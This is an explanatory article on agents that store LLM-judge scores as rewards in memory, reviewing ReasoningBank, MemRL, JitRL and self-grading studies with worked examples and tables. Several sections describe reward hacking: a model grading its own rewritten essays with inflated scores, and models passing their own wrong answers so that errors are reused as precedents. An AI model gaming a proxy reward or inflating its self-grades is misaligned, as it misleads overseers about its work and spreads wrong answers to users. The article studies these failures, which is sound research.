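# Using an LLM judge's scores as stored rewards in agents that learn from experience

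## How agents learn from scored experience, and what changes when an LLM supplies the score

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a database. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed after deployment, so an agent that makes a mistake tends to repeat it. Retraining can correct this, but it is expensive and can damage abilities the model already had. Some agents use a cheaper method, which is to keep a memory of past attempts, look up the ones that resemble the current task, and place them in the model's prompt as precedents.

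One attempt, or episode, consists of the request, the agent's actions and the result. The agent saves each episode with a score, the stored reward, which affects how the agent uses the episode later. Ideally the score would equal the true outcome U, which is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it did not, according to a reference answer, a test or a person who checks. In deployment, usually nobody knows U when the agent saves the episode, so a language model, called an LLM judge, reads the episode and supplies a score as a proxy for U. The judge is reference-free when it has no correct answer to compare with, and its score is a self-grade when the same model produced the episode.

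### The memory loop

Suppose an agent answers billing questions for a telephone company, and a customer writes that her March bill shows two monthly charges. The agent looks up the account, sees that she changed plan on 12 March, and replies that the company will automatically credit the old plan's charge on the next bill. The reply is clear and polite but wrong, because the company issues that credit only on request. A judge finds no error in the exchange and gives it a score of 1, and the agent saves the request, its actions and the score.

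In April another customer changes plans mid-month and asks the same question. The software compares a numerical representation of his question with those of past questions and retrieves the March episode. The agent reads that episode, which is marked as a success, and repeats its explanation without opening the credit rules. The judge passes that reply too, so the memory now holds two episodes with the same mistake, both marked as successes.

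Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, gave the loop a formal statement. A stored case is a triple of state, action and reward (s, a, r), and the probability that the agent takes action a is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the cases c in the memory M.

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the language model chooses a after reading that case. The language model stays fixed. The agent's behaviour changes because M grows with every episode and, in some designs, because the agent also learns a better μ. In the billing example, p is the same in March and April, but the April prompt contains a bad precedent.

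### What a stored score does

One use of a score is to decide which episodes an agent can store and learn from. Agent Workflow Memory, one of the systems that *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares with its own, extracts reusable workflows from successful trajectories and stores those. If an LLM judge decides which trajectories succeeded, the agent will store workflows from failed episodes that the judge passes and keep nothing from good ones that it rejects.

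Ranking is a subtler job. In MemRL, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, each memory holds an intent (the request in numerical form), an experience and a utility Q. Retrieval runs in two phases. The system first collects memories whose intent is similar enough to the new request, then re-ranks this pool by (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q, with both terms rescaled to a common spread. A weight of λ = 0.5 worked best in the authors' tests; similarity alone let through memories that looked relevant and did not help, while Q alone made performance erratic. After the task, every memory that was in the prompt receives the update

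Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old),

where r is the reward for the new task and α the learning rate. So Q measures how well tasks go when the agent uses the memory, which can differ from whether the original episode succeeded. Credit is also rough. If the agent reads three memories and succeeds, all three gain, including one that contributed nothing.

Memento's simpler variant ranks past cases by similarity and uses the score to indicate how far the agent should trust each one. Its planner, the model that breaks a research question into subtasks, receives past tasks with their plans and a mark for success or failure. The memory keeps failures so that the planner can avoid repeating them. A second variant ranks cases by predicted reward. It trains a small neural network to predict whether a case will lead to success on the present task, and retrieves the cases with the highest predictions.

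The score can also determine what kind of lesson an agent draws from an episode. ReasoningBank labels its own episodes as successes or failures and distils strategies from both. A wrong label reverses the advice, so a mistake to avoid becomes a practice to follow.

The last of these jobs is removal, and the closest example among the older systems is MemoryBank. Zhou and colleagues describe a forgetting schedule that lets old, little-used material fade and strengthens facts relevant to the user. This schedule does not depend on whether the agent was judged to have succeeded. A system that prunes by a judge's verdicts will keep a bad entry for as long as the judge rates the entry's results as successes.

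JitRL, a system by Li and colleagues, uses the score more directly than any of these. An LLM evaluator reads each finished trajectory and gives every step a reward. The system adds up the rewards that followed each action, discounting later ones, and stores the total. When the agent reaches a similar state, JitRL averages the stored totals for each candidate action, subtracts the average across all the similar past states it retrieved, and shifts the model's preference for that action by the difference. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the agent succeeded in 51.4% of final attempts, compared with 36.3% for the same model without learning and 43.0% for the best competing method that, like JitRL, doesn't update the model's weights.

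How to interpret such results depends on where each system's score came from. JitRL's came from a language model, which the paper lists as a limitation because an evaluator that credits the wrong step may make the agent worse. MemRL and Memento learned from environment feedback. MemRL's average success rate over its benchmarks was 77.2% in the last round, compared with 63.1% without memory, and Memento's case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those it had seen. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) rebuilt Memento for mathematics problems and again computed the reward from answer correctness. These figures are good evidence for the loop itself but give no direct evidence about a loop in which a reference-free judge supplies r.

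### Why the true outcome is missing

A researcher running a benchmark has an answer key, but the billing agent does not. Its customers ask because they don't know the answer, and no file contains the correct reply to each message. According to *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty arises when the agent writes to memory, because it must decide what to store and trust before anyone knows whether it succeeded.

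Feedback may come later, a little at a time. The March customer will discover the missing credit in April if she reads her bill, but she may never complain. A thank-you in the chat shows only that she found the reply pleasant. A dispute two months later might concern a different charge, and by then the agent may have reused the episode many times.

People could check every episode, but that would be expensive. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on a few dozen essays. They recruited 23 annotators, tested them on essays of known quality, paid them 25 dollars an hour and assigned three to each version of each essay. A company that reviewed its agent's billing replies this carefully would lose most of what it saves by using the agent.

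The judge scores an episode from its text instead of its outcome. That text includes the question, the agent's steps, any tool results, the final reply and perhaps a list of criteria. The judge can use it to check whether the reply addresses the question, whether the figures match the account record and whether the tone is right, but it cannot see next month's bill. If the agent never opened the credit rules, they are missing from the transcript too, and the judge must rely on its own assumptions about how telephone companies issue credits. Self-grading is weakest in this case, because the same model wrote the reply using the same assumptions.

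### The score as a proxy reward

When an agent stores a judge's scores in memory, they change what it does next, and its actions produce new episodes for the judge to score. A wrong score therefore affects the agent's later behaviour, as well as misleading anyone who reads it in a report. This loop optimises the agent's behaviour for the stored reward, as reinforcement learning does. A familiar failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in the quality it stands for.

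Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen without any change to a model's weights. They used one model as both judge and author. As judge, it graded a college application essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and added comments; as author, it rewrote the essay to meet them. The process ran for five rounds, starting from 23 essays by human applicants. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above those of the human annotators, whose scores fell in the last round. Human and model scores kept rising together only on grammar and punctuation.

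The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was statistically significant only when the author and judge saw the same amount of the previous dialogue. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which read one essay at a time without the dialogue, stayed close to the human annotators. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its essays did improve in the later rounds, so the experiment left open whether stronger models would still have the problem.

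Most memory loops grade one episode at a time, so their judges are more like the one whose scores stayed close to the humans' scores. The essay result therefore does not directly apply to them. Later work described a different way to reach the same failure, through stored scores. According to Asadolahi and colleagues, a judge only has to pass a wrong episode once. A stored reward persists and the agent consults it again, whereas the essay scores disappeared when the conversation ended.

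One definition of a memory's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it times the trust that the agent places in it. An inflated score can raise either factor. Suppose retrieval probability is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a lower T concentrates retrieval on the highest scores, and the memory store holds 90 correct episodes with Q = 1 and 10 wrong ones. If T is 0.5 and the wrong episodes are correctly scored 0, they receive about 1.5% of retrievals. If the judge scores them 1 as well, they receive 10%, nearly seven times as much. Retrieval by similarity alone, as in Memento's simpler variant, removes this effect because the score no longer affects which episodes are retrieved. But the agent still reads the score, so it trusts a wrong episode marked as a success as much as a real one. The episode's influence then grows by the ratio of the agent's trust in successes to its trust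 in failures.

The agent also reuses some memories far more often than others. A wrong reply about an obscure tax form may go unused in memory for a year, while a wrong reply about mid-month plan changes comes up every week. An audit that samples stored episodes at random counts the two errors equally, so it will miss how much more the second one affects customers. In the paper's analysis, the worst case is when score inflation and reuse are positively associated among the wrong memories, so that the agent most often consults the ones the judge overrated most.

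This argument concerns wrong labels more than failed episodes. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) retrieved past trajectories from a fixed bank and labelled them in the prompt as successes or failures where the outcome was known. After they trained their models to use these trajectories, the gains often persisted with imperfect experience and sometimes even with the agent's own failed attempts. Failures also seem to be useful in MemRL, where they produced about 12% of the memories in the highest band of Q. Zhang and colleagues interpret these as useful near-misses, and they could trust that interpretation because the reward came from the environment. With a lenient judge, a failure with a high Q might be a useful near-miss or an overrated error, and Q would look the same in both cases.

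### Leniency, sensitivity and the share of wrong precedents

Two rates describe a judge that passes or fails each episode. Leniency, L, is the share of failed episodes that it passes. Sensitivity, S, is the share of successful episodes that it passes. A perfect judge has L = 0 and S = 1. Overall accuracy combines the two rates, so it hides leniency, which fills the memory with bad precedents.

Call a stored episode a trusted memory if it carries a success mark and the agent may use it as a precedent. Let e be the agent's error rate. Out of N episodes, eN fail and the judge passes eLN of them; (1 − e)N succeed and it passes (1 − e)SN. The share of trusted memories that are wrong is therefore

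eL / (eL + (1 − e)S).

Suppose the billing agent gets 30% of its replies wrong, and the judge has L = 0.5 and S = 0.9. Of 1,000 replies, 300 are wrong and 700 are right. The judge passes 150 of the wrong replies and 630 of the right ones, so 150 of the 780 trusted memories, about 19%, are wrong. Yet reward inflation, the amount by which a stored reward exceeds the true outcome, averages only 8 percentage points, since 78% of replies pass and 70% deserve to. The average is this small because the 70 right replies that the judge fails offset part of the 150 wrong ones that it passes.

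The odds that a trusted memory is wrong are e/(1 − e) multiplied by L/S, and the judge affects only L/S. If L equals S, the judge's verdicts carry no information, and trusted memories are wrong as often as the agent is. If a judge halves both L and S, the agent stores fewer episodes, but the same proportion of them are wrong. With S held at 0.9, the proportion of trusted memories that are wrong is as follows.

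| Agent's error rate | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 | L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 60% | 14% | 45% | 60% |

So a judge that is adequate for an agent that rarely fails can be poor for one that fails often. This is a problem because the agent that fails often has more to learn.

The analysis so far assumes that e is fixed. If wrong precedents cause new errors, e rises with the share of wrong precedents in memory, which increases that share further. Asadolahi and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that any such feedback makes the share settle at a higher level than the formula gives. They also measured the effect in a database-query agent.

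### Random, uniform and concentrated errors

Two judges with the same L and S can do different amounts of harm, depending on where their errors fall. The first case is a judge that makes occasional random errors. Under MemRL's update rule, Q moves towards the average of the rewards that a memory collects, and Zhang and colleagues show that Q's long-run variance is at most α/(2 − α) times that of the rewards. For α = 0.1 this is about 5%, so occasional errors in both directions largely cancel if the agent reuses the memory often enough. Memento's simpler variant stores each case with one score and does not revise it, so a wrong score stays in memory.

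Next, suppose the judge is equally lenient everywhere. If tasks that use a certain memory succeed with frequency u, their average judged reward is uS + (1 − u)L, or L + (S − L)u. With L = 0.5 and S = 0.9, a useless memory tends towards 0.5 and a perfect one towards 0.9. The range is narrower and higher, but better memories still score higher, and MemRL undoes most of the distortion by rescaling Q before ranking. In JitRL, an equal rise in all stored totals cancels when the system subtracts the local average, at least for actions the agent has tried before. Untried actions can be ranked too low, because JitRL sometimes assigns them a value of zero while the other values are inflated. Uniform leniency can also harm a system that relies on the success mark, as in the billing example, where a judge with one fixed leniency produced the 19% of wrong precedents.

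Errors that cluster on particular kinds of task are worse, because they change how memories rank. Suppose the billing judge passes 80% of wrong replies about plan changes, where a confident explanation sounds plausible, but only 10% of wrong replies about invoices, where it can compare the figures with the account record. It passes 90% of correct replies on both subjects. A plan-change memory that leads to success 20% of the time then receives an average reward of 0.82, while an invoice memory that leads to success 70% of the time receives 0.66. When a customer's question touches both subjects and both memories are similar enough to it to be candidates, the plan-change memory ranks higher despite succeeding less often, and further reuse entrenches that ranking.

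Subtracting a constant from every score would not fix this. Asadolahi and colleagues state as a lemma that any correction based only on the stored score must treat two memories with equal scores the same way, even when one is right and the other is wrong. Telling them apart requires evidence about the particular memory, such as the text of the company's credit rules.

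## Agents that improve on their own verdicts: ReasoningBank and similar systems

The strongest evidence that an agent can learn from its own verdicts comes from ReasoningBank, a memory system from Google Cloud and two universities (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave web and software agents a stream of tasks without an answer key. An LLM judged each attempt, the agent used the verdict to draw lessons from it, and success rates rose on all three benchmarks.

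### From a verdict to a lesson

ReasoningBank's memory starts empty. When the agent finishes a task, a judge running on the same model as the agent labels the attempt a success or a failure. If the user wanted information, the judge's instructions require the reply to contain it or say that it is unavailable. If the user wanted to reach a page or change its content, the judge ignores the reply and examines the actions and the final state of the page. The instructions also warn about missing steps. For example, an agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without first sorting them by number of searches has probably failed.

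The same model then turns the episode into at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model is instructed to explain why the attempt worked if it succeeded, or what went wrong and how to prevent it if it failed. Either way, the advice shouldn't depend on a particular website or request.

When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past request and adds the lessons from that episode to the agent's instructions. The agent must discuss at each step whether to use them. The system never deletes or re-scores a lesson, so a verdict affects the memory only once, when it determines which kind of lesson the model writes.

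In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the date of her first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent looks only at a table of recent orders and gives the date of the latest one. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opens the full order history and finds the right date.

### Gains on WebArena and SWE-Bench-Verified

Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent that had no memory and with two older designs, Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM). Synapse shows the agent past trajectories as examples, and AWM extracts reusable routines from them. The tests used 684 WebArena tasks and SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix in real code repositories. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

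| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini-2.5-flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini-2.5-pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini-2.5-flash | 34.2 | 35.4 | – | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini-2.5-pro | 54.0 | 53.4 | – | 57.4 |

Reward inflation can't explain these gains, because the agents learned from the judge's verdicts but the benchmarks scored them without the judge. WebArena compares the agent's final answer or page state with a fixed goal, and SWE-Bench-Verified runs test scripts on the agent's code.

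The WebArena gains for the two Gemini models, 8.3 and 7.2 percentage points, are large enough to take seriously. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points if the runs with and without memory were independent samples. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the gains are 4.6 and 3.4 points with a standard error of about 3, so neither is convincing alone, although both are positive. The runs with and without memory used the same tasks, which probably makes the real uncertainty somewhat smaller. All of these models are from 2025, and newer models are stronger agents and may be stronger judges, so their gains may differ in size.

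Synapse and AWM also used an LLM judge in these tests, with the same retrieval method as ReasoningBank. On WebArena with Gemini-2.5-flash, Synapse gained 1.6 points over no memory and AWM gained 3.6, compared with 8.3 for ReasoningBank. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AWM did slightly worse than no memory. So most of ReasoningBank's advantage seems to come from what it writes down after the verdict. It stores general advice, which is easier to reuse than a full trajectory or a fixed routine.

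The verdict still had some effect. On WebArena's 187 Shopping tasks, Gemini-2.5-flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from judged successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from judged failures as well. AWM's completion rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it included failures, perhaps because a routine from a failed attempt is a bad example to copy, while a description of what went wrong can still help.

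The agent did worse when it received lessons from more past episodes. It completed 49.7% of the Shopping tasks with lessons from one episode, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicting or noisy advice. Retrieving only one episode also limits how much bad advice can reach the agent at once.

With Gemini-2.5-flash, the judge used about 4% of the system's tokens. The whole system used only 4.3% more tokens than the agent without memory, because lessons shortened many attempts.

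### How accurate the judge was, and how much that mattered

On the Shopping tasks, the judge's labels matched the true outcomes 72.7% of the time. To test whether a better judge would have helped, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, from 100% down to 50% (chance level), by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rate was similar at every accuracy between 70% and 90%.

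In the Google blog post *ReasoningBank*, Yan and Lee (2026) conclude that self-judgement need not be perfectly accurate and that the system is "quite robust against judgment noise". This is a fair reading for random noise, and the system's design offers a plausible explanation. Suppose an agent finds a purchase date by opening the full order history. A correct label leads to advice to check the full history. If the attempt is wrongly labelled a failure, the model has to explain a failure that didn't happen, but it may still write something harmless, such as advice to confirm that the list is complete. The agent can also ignore a lesson that doesn't fit the task.

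However, a flat result on 187 tasks doesn't rule out a modest effect. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so a drop of three or four points when judge accuracy falls from 90% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. That would be about a third of the 10.7 points that memory added on these tasks.

Random flips also make both types of error occur at the same rate. A simulated judge with accuracy A passes a share 1 − A of failed episodes (its leniency, L) and a share A of successful ones (its sensitivity, S). A real judge with the same accuracy can have quite different values of L and S. The next table shows three ways of dividing the errors, given the true success rate of 49.7% and the accuracy of 72.7%. It is an illustrative calculation, not a result from the paper.

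| How the errors fall | L | S | Wrong among judged successes | Wrong among judged failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates on both sides | 27.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| Every error is a false pass | 54.3% | 100% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Every error is a false fail | 0% | 45.1% | 0% | 35.2% |

If every error is a false pass, more than a third of the attempts judged successful are failures, and the agent receives explanations of why they worked. If the errors are all false fails, the judged successes are real, but the agent receives warnings against methods that worked. The simulation covers only the first row, so it can't show which of the other two is worse or whether either would cancel the gain.

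The 72.7% figure also depends on how WebArena scores tasks. WebArena marks a task as successful only if the answer or page state precisely matches a fixed goal. If the agent gives the right price in an unexpected format, the benchmark may reject it, and a judge that accepts it will appear to be wrong. A careful person might therefore agree with the judge more often than the benchmark does, or less often if an answer matched the goal by luck.

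### Errors on the agent's blind spots

The simulation also spreads errors evenly over the tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten kinds of task ten times each, and the judge mislabels 27 of the 100 attempts. If the errors are random, each kind of task gets two or three wrong labels on average. The judge will sometimes pass an agent that misreads order histories, but most of the agent's failures will still produce a lesson about what to fix.

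Now suppose the same 27 errors all fall on three kinds of task, nine on each. Accuracy is still 73%, and the labels on the other seven kinds are all correct, but almost all the labels on these three are wrong. If the errors are false passes, the memory reinforces the agent's wrong methods, as it did in the billing example, on the kinds of task where the agent most needs to learn.

Such clusters are plausible in ReasoningBank because the same model does the task and judges the result, so the judge may repeat the agent's mistake of treating the recent orders as the full history. Random flips remove this link between the agent's errors and the judge's, because they are unrelated to what the model knows. A better test would keep the overall accuracy fixed and put the wrong labels on tasks that the agent tends to fail.

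ReasoningBank's result with a weaker model is somewhat reassuring. With Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, success on the Shopping tasks rose from 17.1% to 24.1%. If Gemma's verdicts were also 72.7% accurate, with equal error rates on successes and failures, about 54% of the attempts it judged successful would have been failures, even at the higher success rate. So either Gemma judged its failures more accurately than that, or its lessons remained useful despite many wrong labels. The gain is only about 13 tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

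### JitRL's scores for single steps

JitRL's evaluator has a harder job because it must score every step. Li and colleagues let the agent attempt each WebArena task five times in a row. With Gemini-2.5-flash, the agent succeeded in 46.98% of all attempts using JitRL and 35.63% without learning.

Allowing five attempts at the same task favours a system with memory, and a deployed agent may never see an identical request again. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the agent could retrieve memories only from other tasks. Its gain over an agent without learning ranged from 1.5 points on GitLab, a code-hosting site, to 18.6 points on a Reddit-style forum. This range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how much the tasks on a site have in common.

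The evaluator scores each WebArena step from −3 to +3 based on whether the step was useful and how certain the evaluator is. A step gets +3 if the evaluator is certain it was useful, and +1 if it might have been useful but the evaluator is very uncertain. Harmful or useless steps get the corresponding negative scores. The stored reward therefore reflects the evaluator's confidence more than how much the step contributed, and mistakes made with high confidence do the most damage.

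Later scores do little to correct such a mistake. JitRL discounts the scores that follow a step, and on WebArena the discount factor is only 0.1. If the evaluator wrongly gives a step +3 and then gives the next two steps −3 each, the stored total is 3 − 0.3 − 0.03 = 2.67. With a factor of 0.5, which Li and colleagues used for text games, the total would be 0.75. The low factor stops a bad ending from discrediting good early steps, but it also makes the stored total depend almost entirely on the evaluator's score for the step itself.

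JitRL can also magnify small errors. It subtracts the local average from each action's value, then divides the results by the largest absolute difference. Suppose two actions have average stored totals of 2.1 and 1.9. Their differences from the average are +0.1 and −0.1, which become +1 and −1 after the division. Totals of 3 and −3 would give the same result. When two actions are almost equally good, a slight but consistent bias in the evaluator can therefore determine which one gets +1 and which gets −1.

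Li and colleagues prove that JitRL's estimates approach the true values as its memory grows. The proof assumes that the errors in the stored totals average zero for every combination of state and action, so that they cancel out over many episodes. An evaluator that always overrates a particular click breaks this assumption, and JitRL's estimate for that click would then settle on the wrong value as episodes accumulate.

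JitRL's results on text adventure games are a different kind of evidence, because the games award points for real progress. JitRL's average score on Zork 1 was 53.0 over 50 episodes, compared with 8.5 for an agent that did not learn. But its evaluator is instructed to match the scale of the rewards in the trajectory for these games. The result therefore shows that an LLM can divide credit among steps when it has an outside signal to work from, but not that it could have done so alone.

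Other methods gained less from the agent's own assessments. Reflexion, in which an agent writes a critique of each attempt and reads it before the next, raised the average over all WebArena tasks to 41.08%, but lowered the average on tasks that involve online maps from 30.62% to 29.38%. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to misleading feedback, but a drop of about one point is weak evidence of harm.

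### Labels from a model that has seen what happened

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, in which a critic, rather than the agent, learns from the memory. The critic is a model that estimates, before the agent takes an action, how likely that action is to advance the task. This is difficult because an action can look sensible and still fail. For example, a shell command may be correctly written but depend on a file that doesn't exist.

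After each attempt, a hindsight model reads the whole trajectory, including the environment's response to each action, and labels every step as productive or unproductive. It does this several times and takes the majority vote. The system saves each label with a summary of the environment's response and the critic's original estimate. When the agent later proposes a similar action, the critic reads past examples of productive and unproductive steps, along with how confident it was about each.

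Zeng and colleagues tested three critic models on four benchmarks of web, phone and shell tasks. They evaluated the critics against rule-based labels, which the hindsight model never received. One measure was calibration error, the average gap between the critic's stated confidence and the share of actions that were productive. On shell tasks with GPT-4.1 as the critic, the error was 0.392 for the best method without training or a memory and 0.181 with the experience bank. The bank had the lowest error, or tied for it, in all twelve combinations of critic and benchmark.

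The critics improved much more at stating their confidence accurately than at picking out bad actions. Given one productive and one unproductive action chosen at random, the critic with the bank gives the productive one the higher estimate 64% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% by chance. An operator could use these estimates to decide which actions a person should review, but many bad actions would still get through.

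Two features of this design limit the damage from a wrong label. The critic can read the environment's response beside the label, so it may notice that a command labeled productive returned an error. And the hindsight model labels each new trajectory without reading the old labels, so it does not directly copy its earlier mistakes. The majority vote helps less because it only removes labels that vary from one reading to the next. If the model misreads an error message the same way every time, the wrong label still gets the majority.

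On the benchmarks of recorded trajectories, the critic's estimates also didn't affect what the agent did. These tests show that hindsight labels can improve a critic's confidence, but they don't cover a closed loop, in which the critic's mistakes would change the agent's next attempts and therefore the next labels.

### What the judges could see

None of these judges had the correct answer, but they had different amounts of evidence from outside the agent. ReasoningBank's judge read the final page. For earlier pages, it depended largely on the agent's reasoning, which Ouyang and colleagues used in place of the long page contents. This works well if the task was to change a setting and the final page shows the new value, but less well if the agent misread an earlier page or never opened the one that mattered.

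JitRL's evaluator had the result of each WebArena action, so it could check whether a click led to a useful page. The hindsight model in the experience bank also had the environment's response to every step. On shell tasks, that response can act as an answer-free check, a test that exposes a wrong result without requiring the right one. For example, a "file not found" message shows that a command failed, even if the correct command is unknown. Web pages rarely show errors this clearly, because a wrong search usually returns a normal-looking list of products.

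In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), You, Cai and colleagues describe this as a general limit on judges that only read a log, because the decisive evidence may be in a file, a database or a live web page that the log doesn't include. They recommend judges that look for the missing evidence, for example by running the code again or querying the database. In their comparison of five such judges, the gains were uneven. The benchmarks also mostly tested agreement with people's preferences between answers, which gives little indication of how well these judges would check a web task.

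ReasoningBank can also get evidence by comparing several attempts at the same task. In an extended version, the agent makes five attempts and the model compares them before writing any lessons. This raised success on WebArena with Gemini-2.5-flash from 48.8% to 51.8%. If two attempts give different dates for a first purchase, at least one must be wrong, and the comparison may show that only one of them opened the full order history. But if all five attempts read only the recent orders and give the same wrong date, the comparison won't reveal the error, whereas a judge that could open the site would find the earlier orders.

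## Self-graded fact memories, and why a second judge may repeat the first one's mistakes

When a model answers a factual question from what it learned in training, its judge has no evidence like the final page or error message a web agent leaves, so it can only compare the answer with its own knowledge. Asadolahi and colleagues studied this case by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answer factual questions and grade its own answers. They stored each question with its answer and grade, then did the same with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4. They used the true answers only afterwards, to measure how good the grades were.

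All three models passed many of their own wrong answers. Leniency, the share of wrong answers a model passed, was 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.35), 0.54 for GPT-5.4-mini (0.49 to 0.58) and 0.41 for GPT-5.4 (0.36 to 0.47). The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they did not establish the true outcomes in the same way for every model. It is safer to conclude that the problem appears in models from two companies, and that the larger GPT-5.4 still passed about two in five of its wrong answers.

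### The Echo Gap

Asadolahi and colleagues write reward inflation as a bias, b = r − U, where r is the self-grade. They use the name Echo Gap for a failure with two parts. Wrong memories have a positive average bias, and the agent reuses the most overvalued of them most:

Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0, where n is the number of times the agent reuses a memory.

The link to reuse is meant to distinguish the Echo Gap from an ordinary grading error, which makes a report inaccurate but may not change what the agent does.

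Both parts are easier to satisfy than they sound. A wrong memory has U = 0, so its bias equals its stored score, and the average bias is positive if the judge passes even one wrong answer. If the agent also retrieves memories by score, it will reuse high-scoring wrong memories more than low-scoring ones. The researchers report a positive association under this kind of retrieval but not its size. The association reflects the retrieval rule more than the models. The fact experiments don't test whether it also appears in an agent that retrieves by similarity alone. It would be a real discovery there, and could arise if, for example, models were most overconfident about the questions that people ask most often.

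### How ranking by score multiplies the error

Suppose retrieval probability is again proportional to e^(Q/T), and the store holds R right memories with a score of 1 and W wrong ones with a score of b. The share of retrievals that goes to wrong memories is then

W·e^(b/T) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)).

In the earlier example, with 10 wrong memories, 90 right ones and T = 0.5, the wrong ones received about 1.5% of retrievals when the judge correctly scored them 0. If the judge gives them 0.8 instead, each has a weight of e^1.6 = 4.95, compared with e² = 7.39 for a right one, and their share rises to 49.5/714.5, or 6.9%, which is 4.7 times as large. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that this multiplier cannot exceed e^(b/T), which is 4.95 here, and that it approaches this limit when wrong memories are rare.

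They also stress that the possible multiplier grows as T falls and retrieval concentrates on the highest scores. This is true but can mislead, because a large multiplier can still leave wrong memories with a small share of retrievals. At T = 0.1 the multiplier in the same example is about 2,900, yet the wrong memories receive only 1.5% of retrievals, because with correct scores they would have received almost none. As long as right memories score higher than wrong ones, lowering T favours the right ones. The real danger is a tie, because if the judge gives the wrong memories a full 1, no setting of T can bring their share below 10%. A judge that only passes or fails answers produces a tie whenever it passes a wrong one.

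### A memory store with very few right answers

To test possible repairs, Asadolahi and colleagues pooled three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, with 100 memories each. Of these 300 memories, 144 were trusted, but only 15 of those were correct.

These counts don't fit the reported leniency. The other 129 trusted memories were wrong, and the store can hold at most 300 − 15 = 285 wrong memories, so leniency in this store was at least 129/285, or 0.45. The reported figure is 0.31, with a confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.35. The most likely explanation is that the two figures describe different samples. By the usual formula, an interval that narrow requires at least roughly 330 wrong answers, more than the store contains. The researchers released their data, so counting the wrong answers behind each figure should show whether the samples differ. Until someone does that, it isn't safe to assume that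 0.31 describes the memories used in the repair experiments.

The published results also suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. If stored scores are 0 or 1, a store with 16 correct answers, 15 of them trusted, reproduces the reported correlation between score and truth before any repair (0.22) and after three of the repairs.

That is an extreme case for a memory system, and it is the main reason 90% of the trusted memories were wrong. If an agent failed 30% of the time, the same judge, with a leniency of 0.45 and a sensitivity of 0.94, would leave about 17% of its trusted precedents wrong. A newer model that knows more of the answers would lower the share of wrong memories even if it graded no more strictly. The experiment is more useful for comparing repairs, since they all started from the same bad store.

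### Six checks on the same memories

Each check gave every memory a second score, V. The researchers then lowered the stored scores of memories that the check rated poorly, without changing the answers or solving the questions again. They measured success by the correlation between stored score and truth.

They also computed two correlations for each check. The first, between V and the true outcome, should be high. The second, between the check's error, ν = V − U, and the bias of the original self-grade, should be close to zero. A high second correlation means that the check tends to overrate the same memories as the self-grade did.

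| Check | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its error with the original bias | Change in how well stored scores track truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model answers again (self-consistency) | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Same model told to look for faults | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | +0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
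| Average of the three GPT-5.4 judges | +0.20 | +0.33 | +0.05 |
| Best weighting of the three, fitted to true labels | +0.42 | +0.30 | not reported |
| Retrieved evidence | +0.76 | +0.05 | +0.59 |
| True labels | 1 | no error | +0.75 |

GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest judge, was no better than guessing. Even a coin toss's errors would have a correlation of about +0.10 with the original bias in this store, because both are calculated by subtracting the same true outcome. The judge's effect on the scores, −0.16, was also the same as when the researchers demoted 123 trusted memories at random. The two larger GPT models did better, but their errors overlapped with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. This overlap would be expected if models from different companies learn the same plausible falsehoods, or lack the same obscure facts and judge by what sounds right.

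GPT-5.4, a stronger judge from another company, produced a gain of 0.10. This gain is small but probably real, since 94% of the researchers' resampled stores showed an improvement. True labels would have given a much larger gain of 0.75.

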